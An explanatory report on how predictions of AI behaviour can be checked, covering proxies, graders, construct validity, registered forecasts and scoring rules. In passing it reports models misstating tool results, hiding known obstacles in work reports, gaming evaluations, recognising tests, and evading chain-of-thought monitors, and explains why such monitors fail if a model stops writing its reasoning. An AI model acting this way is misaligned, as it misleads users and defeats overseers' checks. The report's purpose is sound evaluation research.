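# Checking predictions of AI behaviour when the thing predicted cannot be measured directly

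## What checking a prediction of AI behaviour requires

Validation means measuring how closely predictions match the world. Physicists and engineers developed many of its methods for computer simulations of things like air flow and hot plasma. Predictions about artificial intelligence now need validation too. AI companies predict how often a new model will misbehave, and these predictions can influence the decision to release it. Other people predict what AI systems will be able to do in a few years, or what will happen to jobs. Most of these predictions concern something nobody can record directly.

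To check a prediction that a new chatbot will deceive users less often than the last one, somebody has to decide what to count as deception. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, counts several different things. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports how often each occurred in real ChatGPT conversations with two successive models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 replies, misstated or invented results from tools such as web search rose from 65 with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4, and statements that the model's own written reasoning showed to be untrue rose from 267.7 to 322.3. False claims to be working in the background fell from 16 to 8.3, and claims of first-hand experience in the physical world fell from 49 to 34.5.

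So the prediction would have been right on two counts and wrong on two. A total would not settle whether it was right, because one reply can fall under several headings and nobody has agreed how to weigh a made-up holiday against an invented search result. OpenAI's newer test suites divide deception differently. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists deceptive interactions with users, "blocker deception" and a broken search tool as separate headings. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, again has a page on blocker deception. According to OpenAI's summary of that release, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out obstacles they knew of when they reported on their work. Whether they count as more deceptive therefore depends on which test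 result is used.

### From the thing predicted to the thing recorded

Even the four rates for GPT-5.4 measure how often software applied a label, which is not strictly how often the model deceived. A few terms help distinguish the two.

The *target quantity* is what a prediction is about, in this case how often the model deceives people. An *observable* is something we can record and compare with the prediction, such as the share of replies that a grader flags as deceptive. The *grader* is the person, program or language model that labels the replies. A *proxy* is an observable used in place of a target quantity that nobody can record. In the ChatGPT study, the grader was itself an OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, which judged the last reply in each conversation against written instructions for each kind of misbehaviour.

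The *measurement procedure* that produces the number consists of the sample, the tools the model had, the grader and the counting rule. Williams and colleagues drew their GPT-5.4 sample from two weeks in March 2026 and only from users who let OpenAI use their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. A different sample could have given a different rate for the same model.

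Changing only how answers are scored can change how models rank. HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, can reward long answers, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published alongside the model, gives scores both with and without a penalty for length. Of the eight models compared, GPT-5.1 scores highest without the penalty (64.2) and lowest with it (50.9).

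A careful forecast therefore states how the outcome will be measured. In the same card, OpenAI predicts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol "would be graded as violating our harassment policy". Because the prediction is about grades, somebody can check it later, but it leaves open how often the grader misses harassment or flags it wrongly.

### Verification and validation

Verification and validation are easy to confuse. *Verification* is checking whether the people who produced a number calculated it correctly, and *validation* is checking whether the number matches the world. *Validation in Fusion Research* (Terry, Greenwald and colleagues, 2008) defines both terms in a glossary for physicists who simulate the hot gas inside fusion reactors. It describes verification as an exercise in mathematics and computer science that establishes that a program solves its equations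 and how large the errors in the solution are. It describes validation as an exercise in physics that determines how accurately the simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model".

Both kinds of failure occur in AI. Williams and colleagues at one stage recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, when the measured rate was 267.7. Somebody had copied the figure wrongly, which made their method look better than it was. This was a verification error, and they could correct it once they noticed it. If every figure had been copied correctly but the grader could not tell a fabricated fact from an honest mistake, that would be a validation error, and rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal it. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) draws the same contrast for simulations of physical events, saying that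 engineers can carry out verification with a high degree of confidence but that validation is the bottleneck.

General-purpose AI makes checking harder. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that such a system has no single task, so there is no specification to verify it against. The paper also uses an example to explain why validation needs a stated use. In it, six hypothetical systems for driving cars each perform at 62.5% on average. One does badly on winding roads, another does badly in fog, and a third fails in no discernible pattern. The average may be accurate for someone who insures a whole fleet but nearly useless to a passenger about to cross a mountain pass in fog.

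The demand that validation should produce a number comes from engineering and physics. Terry and colleagues adopted it from neighbouring fields such as fluid dynamics. Their situation resembles the one in AI, because in a fusion plasma "many crucial quantities cannot be measured" and physicists have to infer them through further models. They objected that researchers would plot a simulation against an experiment, call the agreement "reasonable" and move on. They wrote that this is not validation, because the judgement is qualitative. They wanted researchers to state the largest difference to expect between prediction and reality at a given level of confidence, and to derive that tolerance from the comparison, as a grade, instead of fixing it beforehand. They also proposed rating each observable by its primacy level (how many other measurements and assumptions go into it) and its responsiveness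 (how strongly it changes when the underlying quantity changes).

Stating a prediction as a number lets readers measure its error and compare it with other predictions. Williams and colleagues forecast that a grader would flag 36.5 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in ChatGPT as harassment. After release they measured 63.4, about 1.7 times the forecast. The previous model's rate had been 56.0, so predicting no change would have been much closer. A simple rival prediction of this kind is called a *baseline*. A forecasting method that cannot beat it has not yet shown that it is useful, even if its forecasts look close to the measured rates.

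The fusion work gives AI researchers a standard more than a finished tool. Terry and colleagues reported that they knew of nothing in fusion research that had yet met the requirements for validation, and that nobody had tried their proposed scoring formula on a real comparison.

### Why AI systems lack clean observables

People infer an AI model's capability from the tasks it completes, and the inference depends on the choice of tasks. They have no instrument comparable to a thermometer, which responds to temperature through a mechanism that physicists understand. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives its score as 59, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The index combines nine evaluations, and Gemini led on four of them. Artificial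 Analysis rated Claude better at programming and three other models better at knowledge work. Because Gemini led by only one point, a modest change in how the nine evaluations are weighted could plausibly reverse the order.

Measuring how often a behaviour occurs requires a grader to label replies, and when the behaviour is uncommon, even a small error rate can badly distort the result. A grader that wrongly flagged one innocent reply in a thousand would produce about 100 false flags per 100,000 replies, which is more than the measured rate at which GPT-5.2 lied about its tools. Graders can also become less accurate over time. For several of OpenAI's categories, the grader looks for signs that the model knew better in its chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer. If a later model stopped writing such things down, the measured rate would fall even if the behaviour remained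 as common. This worry is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI concedes in its summary of GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, that in some tests the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

Failure rates in tests can differ widely from those in ordinary use. Developers choose many test prompts because they are hard, so failure rates on them run far above those in real traffic. On OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content 6.7% of the time, while Williams and colleagues measured 0.11% in ChatGPT conversations. Tests can also understate failures. The prompts about extremism drew none from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, while the rate in real conversations rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Results from outside testers need the same caution. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which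 relays a TechCrunch report, cites the testing startup Gray Swan's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its evaluation in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. That rate may not hold for a programmer's actual projects, which differ from those scenarios.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, along with 5.38% of the real conversations. It mostly recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can identify tests when asked, but not that it was thinking about whether it was being tested at the time. Without being asked, it reasoned explicitly that it was under evaluation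 in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Fusion researchers have no equivalent problem, because a probe may disturb a plasma but the plasma cannot recognise that it is being measured. Predictions about deception are harder to check, because a lower rate in testing could mean either that the model is more honest or that it behaves better when it recognises a test.

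Tests also change over time, which can make a prediction hard or impossible to check. OpenAI moved to harder prompts after its models came close to the maximum score on the older set, and in the GPT-5.6 card it merged the hate and harassment categories. It warns that readers should generally not compare scores across cards, because policies, graders and datasets keep changing. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but after the model's release it reported that it could not fairly compare them with the outcomes because its measurement pipeline had changed too much in between. Within three weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the model's change log that it had corrected a misconfigured health evaluation and updated some of its alignment tests.

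Finally, some predictions cannot be checked yet because the outcome has not happened. The wait is months for a prediction about the next model and decades for one about the middle of the century, however good the graders are.

### How far agreement can go

Even if forecasts match the observations, the match does not prove that the model behind them is true. The best-known statement of this limit is *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), which discusses computer models of groundwater and rock, some of them used to argue that a nuclear waste site would be safe. Such models describe open systems, where the result depends on conditions that the model leaves out or includes only roughly, so every prediction rests on extra assumptions. If a prediction fails, there may be no way to tell which assumption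 was at fault. If it succeeds, a different model might have given the same answer, or two errors might have cancelled out. Concluding from a correct prediction that the model is true is a logical fallacy, like concluding that it is raining because someone who said he would stay at home if it rained is at home. Agreement can *confirm* a model, more strongly as the observations become more numerous and varied, but only ever partially. Oreskes et al. supposed in passing that the same holds for models in artificial intelligence. They also cited a review of five cases in which researchers compared a model's forecast with later events, and none of the five had predicted the future accurately.

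Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists and other modellers disagreed about whether validation is possible. Some called it essential, some called it impossible, and others held that a model can only be shown to be wrong. Much of the disagreement is about what the word means. If validating a model means proving it true, Oreskes and colleagues are right that it can't be done. But they accepted describing a model by the precision and accuracy of its fit and by its performance relative to other models, which is close to what the fusion physicists meant by validation for an intended use. This report uses that narrower sense, in which validation means measuring the gap between prediction and observation, with its uncertainty, for a stated purpose. Oreskes and colleagues' argument still applies when past accuracy is used to infer future accuracy. A method that forecast one chatbot well has been tested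 on that chatbot's users and tools, and the next release may change both.

### The kinds of prediction

How hard a prediction is to check depends on the behaviour it concerns. Rates of behaviour in ordinary use are the easiest to check, since a developer can start counting within days of a release. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which has an unreleased model answer messages from past conversations, forecasts such rates. Rare behaviour is harder to check, even with a perfect grader. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so its absence from the sample is only weak evidence that it doesn't occur.

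Predictions of capability include a company's estimate, before it pays for an expensive training run, of how the finished model will score. The score is easy to record, but it is less clear what it represents. Predictions about effects on people also involve a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a software firm that wants to know how many working hours an AI assistant will save it over six months. The answer depends on how long the same work would have taken without the assistant. The paper also lists a user's growing dependence on a chatbot over a long period, which has no settled measure.

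The outcomes furthest from direct measurement are those that nobody can yet observe, such as the date when AI systems will match human experts at most kinds of work. Until that date arrives, researchers can record only what forecasters predict, how their predictions change, and how well they did on questions whose answers are now known.

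## Writing the prediction down before the outcome is known

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reviewed her forecasts for 2025 in a January 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had predicted that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach about $17 billion, which was very close to their total revenue for the year. But the survey she had answered asked for annualised December revenue (December's revenue times twelve), which was about $30.5 billion, so her forecast was far too low.

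### The parts of a checkable prediction

Cotra could settle the matter because the survey specified the quantity and its unit. Some forecasts specify nothing that a grader can measure. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. One of the open forecasts in its *AI predictions for 2027* reads, in full, "AGI 2027." People who disagree about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means could look at the same systems in 2027 and reach opposite verdicts.

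The *population* is the set of models, users or tasks that the number covers. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on "a major leaderboard". The report later graded this prediction as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked first on one web development leaderboard, though it noted that this was not an overall lead. There are many leaderboards, so a forecaster who doesn't name one has many chances to be right.

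If a prediction doesn't specify the *measurement procedure*, results that have little to do with the original question can count towards it. Cotra gave a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI would win the card game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player. She wanted to know how well a model learns an unfamiliar game, so she required a generic harness, meaning that the software supplying the model's tools, memory and instructions could not be built for that game. A specialised harness would leave the model with less to learn. By August, one project's agents had won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up, using a harness highly optimised for the game. Cotra's wording would have excluded this project even if it had reached expert level.

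A *time window* stops a forecaster from waiting indefinitely for a prediction to come true. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not happened a year later, so the prediction was a miss, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The window also has to include the event being predicted. The report also forecast that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026, but the grading came out before the November vote.

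For the *point estimate and interval*, Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon is a good model. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. She predicted that the longest one reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would be below about 15. Without that second figure, readers could not tell whether a result of 14 hours should count as a surprise. The *baseline* is the earlier trend, which she says in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. If the outcome were 22 hours, extending the trend would have predicted it about as well as she did.

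Forecasters also need to choose the *scoring rule* before the outcome is known, because different scores can favour different methods. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour had a better log loss than a baseline prediction of no change in 11 of 20 categories. Log loss penalises a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the observed outcome. But Williams and colleagues had registered the average log loss over all the categories as their score, and on that average their method did no better than the baseline. Without the registration, they could have reported the result in those 11 categories as a success.

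Someone then has to decide what the outcome was, which is called *resolution*. Often it is the forecaster. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He may well be right, but he wrote, interpreted and graded the predictions himself. Cotra said that where she could not test a forecast directly, she would go by the judgement of friends who understand current AI. This brings in other people, but she didn't say which friends or what happens if they disagree.

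The last part is a rule for *what happens if the instrument changes*. In January Cotra noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon accurately, and that she was "not thinking too hard" about how this would change the mix of tasks. By the next month METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra now doubted that METR could build enough hard tasks to measure time horizons through the end of the year. She had partly allowed for this by describing her 80th percentile as too long for METR to measure precisely. A fuller rule would specify whether to rescale the new results, by running an old model on the new tasks, or to void the forecast.

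All of this has to be *registered*, meaning recorded in a dated copy that the forecaster can't change. The Slay the Spire forecast posted in January set the threshold at a win rate comparable to a top player's. The version that Cotra quoted in August specified a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is an easier threshold to reach. The difference didn't affect the result this time, because the AI agents fell well short of both.

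### Forecasts that were ambiguous when scored

Cotra's January list included ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. She scored them as of 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026*, on Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game at least as well as a ten-year-old might, and several systems had solved every problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. She thought AI had probably managed a third, making a passable two-hour visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt, and a coherent four-minute video seemed close.

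The remaining easier task was to organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. Fable judged that an AI had probably done this without anyone documenting it, but Sol judged that it probably hadn't happened. The January forecast was about what AI would be *able* to do, so the lack of a known party doesn't settle whether it was right. Cotra suspected that an agent could do it if somebody spent more on setting it up than a birthday party is worth. She had said in January that she was imagining a budget similar to the cost of paying a person, but nobody had tried it with that budget, so she marked the forecast unclear.

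The ambiguous one among the harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. By then, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Cotra was ready to say the task was done, but several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper. The forecast could be read as covering only the mathematics or the whole paper, including the exposition. Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she called the forecast ambiguous and "beaten in spirit".

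This verdict is weak evidence about whether her probabilities were good. If each of the five harder tasks had an independent 20% chance, the expected number of successes would be one, and there would still be about a one in three chance of none. The verdict matters more for her broader conclusion that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, because mathematics seemed furthest ahead. Scoring early also favours that conclusion, since the number of completed tasks could rise between August and December but could not fall.

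### What partial credit does to a record

The State of AI Report grades borderline forecasts as partials. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. Its score is 48% if only hits count and 57% if each partial gets half credit. The 2025 forecasts had 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, so half credit raises that year's score from 20% to 45%.

Those five partials have little in common. The forecast about data centres and elections received half credit because the vote had not happened yet. Another was that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He issued an order against state laws, but the Court made no such ruling. If half of a compound forecast earns half credit, a forecaster can raise the score by adding an easy prediction to a difficult one.

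The line between a partial and a hit has moved as well. In 2021 the report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The report graded this a hit, citing a model that reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, although its definition of a partial includes "a threshold that was approached but not crossed". It also graded as a hit a prediction about large AI companies and chip makers, with a note that the next edition had broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". In other years the grading looks strict. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the team could have claimed seven or eight out of ten that year instead of five.

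Outsiders can find these cases only because the team publishes a reason for every verdict. Neither 48% nor 57% is a good measure of forecasting skill, because the forecasts don't include probabilities. According to the report, most of the forecasts concern unlikely events, so a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well.

### Turning a loose phrase into a number

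A prediction that next year's AI agents will be "impressive but unreliable" could fit almost any outcome. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described the agents it expected in much the same terms.

"Unreliable" might mean that an agent succeeds at a task on Monday and fails at it on Tuesday. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this kind of inconsistency separately from average accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails.

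It might also mean that the work looks finished but isn't. In a note from METR (2026), a researcher describes returning to a piece of AI work based on Slay the Spire, months after first scoring it, and finding moderate problems that had not been obvious. The researcher's impression, given in a lightly reviewed note, was that models often produce work that looks good at first and worse on closer examination. This is only one person's view, but it describes a different fault from inconsistency. Other possible meanings include performance that drops when a user rephrases a request, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls a lack of robustness.

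A registered version could look like this, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | (a) Percentage of attempts that pass a five-minute look. (b) Of the tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, the percentage solved all ten times. (c) Of the attempts that pass the five-minute look, the percentage that fail a full inspection. |
| Population | 100 software jobs drawn at random from a sealed list, each taking a skilled programmer one to four hours |
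| Measurement procedure | Ten attempts per job, one named harness, at most $50 per attempt; two programmers inspect each result and run hidden tests |
| Time window | The agent ranked first on a named public index on 1 June 2027, tested by 31 July |
| Estimate and 80% interval | (a) 80%, from 70 to 90; (b) 40%, from 25 to 55; (c) 30%, from 15 to 45 |
| Baseline | The results of the best agent available on the day of registration, tested in the same way |
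| Scoring rule | Error in percentage points on each quantity, compared with the baseline's error |
| Who decides | A named outside tester; a third programmer settles disagreements |
| If the instrument changes | Test both agents on the new version; if that is impossible, the forecast is void |

Suppose two agents each solve 70% of attempts. The first solves each job seven times out of ten and visibly crashes the other three. The second solves 70 of the 100 jobs every time, and on the other 30 it always hands in plausible work with a hidden fault. Quantity (b) is 0% for the first agent and 100% for the second, and quantity (c) is 0% and 30% respectively. Both agents could be described as "impressive but unreliable", but a user of the first only has to try again after a crash, while a user of the second has to inspect all its work.

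### Testing the forecaster

A forecast may be accurate by luck, or because it required no knowledge of the particular model. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed a method called a *prediction evaluation* to test whether the people who evaluate a model understand it.

In his main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator, which must approve the model before release. The regulator uses these tests to build a second set, which might cover the same kind of task with more varied inputs. It places the developer's staff in a monitored environment where they can't run the new tests on the model. It then gives them a detailed description of each test and asks them to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed. A judge compares their predictions with what the model does.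 If the staff do little better than chance, the regulator might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

The regulator can make the exercise harder by describing only some of the tests, or by limiting the staff's time, computing power or access to the model. Chan warns that these limits must not make accurate prediction impossible even for a well-understood model. He also suggests a comparison group of independent experts who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The group is useful because 50% is often the wrong standard for yes-or-no questions. For example, if the model fails nine tests in ten, someone who always predicts failure is right 90% of the time.

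Chan was unsure whether the scheme is worth the effort. A developer who doubts its initial tests could simply run more of them, and surprising results might not matter if the model behaved safely throughout. People may also be so uniformly bad at these predictions that a regulator would learn little from testing each developer. Underestimating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating it, but a regulator who penalises underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to overestimate everything. To counter this, Chan suggested grading the reasoning along with the answer and penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate.

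No regulator appears to have run the full scheme. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 come close in some respects, but the company set the tests, made the predictions and judged the results itself. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that language models given only a description struggle to predict exact benchmark scores but can give useful signals about which benchmarks are harder.

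*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the closest research example of this practice. Blandfort and Pawar measured twelve AI models on nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when a user pushes back. They tuned their prediction methods on part of the data, fixed their claims, and only then scored the methods on a withheld part. The score was a correlation, where 1 means that predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with measured ones and 0 means no relation. Models that predicted their own behaviour from a description scored 0.04. A separate AI model, acting as an analyst with access to the tested model's record on other parts of the test, scored 0.30. Using the average behaviour of the other models as the prediction scored 0.53.

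That average had an advantage over the analyst because it used the other models' results on the withheld items themselves. The predictors were also AI models and statistical methods, so the experiment isn't direct evidence of how well a developer's staff would do. But it supports Chan's case for a comparison group, since someone could predict a new model fairly well just by knowing how similar models behave. The average of the other models did poorly on one test of whether agents keep to a policy, where it scored −0.09 and no other method scored above 0.24.

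## Choosing what to measure in place of the thing predicted

A forecaster can write down every part of a prediction in advance and still choose an observable that tracks the wrong thing. Some American health systems use software to pick patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. The patients with the greatest need for care should benefit most, but need is hard to measure, so many of these systems predict the cost of each patient's care instead. Sicker people tend to cost more, but cost also depends on whether a person can get care, so software that predicted costs perfectly could still send help to the wrong people. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses one such system, in which Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

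### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem early because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They call such an attribute a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a test score reflects it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the idea for cases where no available measure is good enough to check the test against. An employer can check whether a test with wooden blocks predicts a worker's output by comparing the two directly, but someone who wants to measure "compulsive rigidity" can only compare the test with a psychiatrist's rating, which may be no more accurate than the test. Deception by a chatbot poses a similar problem, since a person reading a transcript also has to infer whether the model had information that contradicted its reply.

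Cronbach and Meehl proposed stating what else should be true if a test works, and then checking it. In their example, a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation could also mean that the test measures academic ambition. But the test correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends, 0.68 with another anxiety scale, and hardly at all with their career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Researchers could similarly check that a grader for deception flags more replies when they instruct a model to lie, mostly agrees with careful human reviewers, and doesn't flag more replies merely because they are longer.

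These checks work only among people who agree on what the construct is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it doesn't. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether an AI is being deceptive when it doesn't mention an obstacle may draw opposite conclusions about whether a test measures deception.

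A proxy can become more trustworthy than whatever people first used to check it. People first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. It then gave more consistent results than touch, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. People now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. An AI grader might likewise become more reliable than the human reviewers who first tested it, but there is no comparable theory of why its labels should track deception.

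### Properties of a good proxy

A proxy should reflect the target and little else. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes a question about which of Maria and John is strong, given only that they often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how each benchmark ranked them. The ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

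A proxy can also miss part of its target. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it failed a test is assuming that anything able to do the dangerous task would have passed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that this assumption doesn't hold if there is a way to do the task that the test doesn't cover. They think testers who understand human attackers well could justify the assumption for misuse, but see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might use methods no human would try.

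*Responsiveness* is how strongly the observable moves when the target moves. For a grader, it depends on *recall*, the share of true cases it flags, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. If a share *d* of replies is deceptive, the grader flags

flagged share = recall × *d* + false-positive rate × (1 − *d*),

so each extra deceptive reply adds, on average, recall minus the false-positive rate. Take a grader with 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If the true rate doubles from 100 to 200 per 100,000 replies, the flags rise from about 110 to about 170, which is an increase of only 55%.

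A more responsive measure isn't always better, because it can magnify small errors in a prediction. Terry and colleagues describe plasma simulations in which a 60% increase in one gradient raised the resulting flows of heat and particles four- to fivefold, so a small error in the gradient could cause a large disagreement about the flows. An AI agent's success on long tasks is similarly sensitive to its reliability at each step. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten independent steps without a mistake. At 95% per step the chance is 60%, so a slight error in forecasting the per-step rate would make the forecast for the whole task look badly wrong.

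The observable should also *separate rival predictions*. OpenAI's harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from the baseline of no change by about 20 per 100,000 replies. A measured rate can distinguish the two predictions if its error is well below this difference. Recording only whether any harassment occurred would not distinguish them, because both predictions imply that some would occur.

The substitute measure needs room to rise or fall. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, notes that two systems that both score 99% may have different capabilities, because the test may be too easy to distinguish strong performers. The same problem occurs at the bottom of a scale. Neither model failed on OpenAI's extremism prompts, so the test did not show the increase seen in real conversations.

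A proxy is less informative if somebody is optimising it. According to Cronbach and Meehl, coaching makes a mental test a poor measure of intellectual ability only if it raises pupils' scores without also improving their schoolwork. AI developers can coach a model without meaning to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that when many researchers try to improve on a popular benchmark, the methods that survive are increasingly those that suit that benchmark. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, models scored markedly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind.

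A model may also distort a test's results by hiding what it can do or would do. The forum post *When can we trust model evaluations?* distinguishes tests of whether a model *could* do something if it tried from tests of whether it *would*. To find out what a model could do, testers can train it on the task, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. Such training does little to show what the model would do by default, so a model that recognises a test of its honesty could behave well during it. The post concludes that ordinary behavioural tests will become unreliable as models become more advanced. That conclusion depends partly on the author's view that models are quite likely to learn to feign good behaviour, which other researchers dispute.

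Finally, someone must be able to estimate the proxy's errors. Cronbach and Meehl show how to set rough limits on them. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which by definition is no part of creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the score has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a problem that calls for creativity, squaring that gives a tentative minimum of 36% for the share that reflects creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variation, which is a wide range but more useful than declaring the test "valid".

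Errors that differ between groups are especially harmful. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that men on dating sites overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. This error would exaggerate the difference in height between men and women, and averaging over more profiles would not remove it. A grader that catches most of one model's lies but few of another's would distort a comparison between the models in the same way.

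### How far a number is from the event

A proxy is usually harder to interpret when it combines more measurements. The fusion physicists track this with the *primacy level*, which is lower when an observable combines fewer other quantities. Their main example concerns particles leaking out of a plasma. The fluctuations in the plasma's density and electric potential are at level 1, along with their wavenumber, which describes how closely spaced the ripples are. Combining the potential with the wavenumber gives the plasma's flow speed (level 2). Combining the flow with the density gives the *flux*, the number of particles crossing a given area each second (level 3). Dividing the flux by how steeply the average density falls towards the edge gives the *diffusivity* (level 4).

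Physicists have often compared simulations with experiments by their diffusivity, but Terry and colleagues consider this a poor test. Diffusivity includes the errors in all the quantities used to calculate it, and the calculation also assumes that particles spread by diffusion. Some errors can cancel. If a simulation makes the density fluctuations 50% too large and the flow a third too small, their product, the flux, still matches the experiment (1.5 × ⅔ = 1). This may have happened in one comparison that Terry and colleagues reproduce. Errors can also reinforce each other, so a mismatch in the flux or diffusivity doesn't reveal which quantity is wrong.

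The claim that a model deceives users about its tools has a similar hierarchy:

| Level | Observable | What it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An event in a transcript: the model reports a search result that the search tool never returned | The log of what the tool returned, and the reply |
| 2 | A grader's label: "misrepresents tool use" | The grader's instructions and its mistakes |
| 3 | The rate of such labels per 100,000 replies | The choice of conversations and the counting rule |
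| 4 | A composite alignment score | Other kinds of misbehaviour and the weight given to each |
| 5 | An overall risk rating | Judgements about severity, safeguards and where to draw the line |

Suppose a developer predicts that a new model will misreport its tools in 100 replies per 100,000 and invent facts in 300. After release, the grader finds 300 replies of the first kind and 100 of the second. Each prediction is wrong by a factor of three, but a composite that adds the two rates is 400, as predicted. A predicted risk rating of "moderate" would probably match too, since a committee could give that rating to many different combinations of rates. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as a general problem for automated tests of AI agents, and models validity as compounding over three layers of the testing process.

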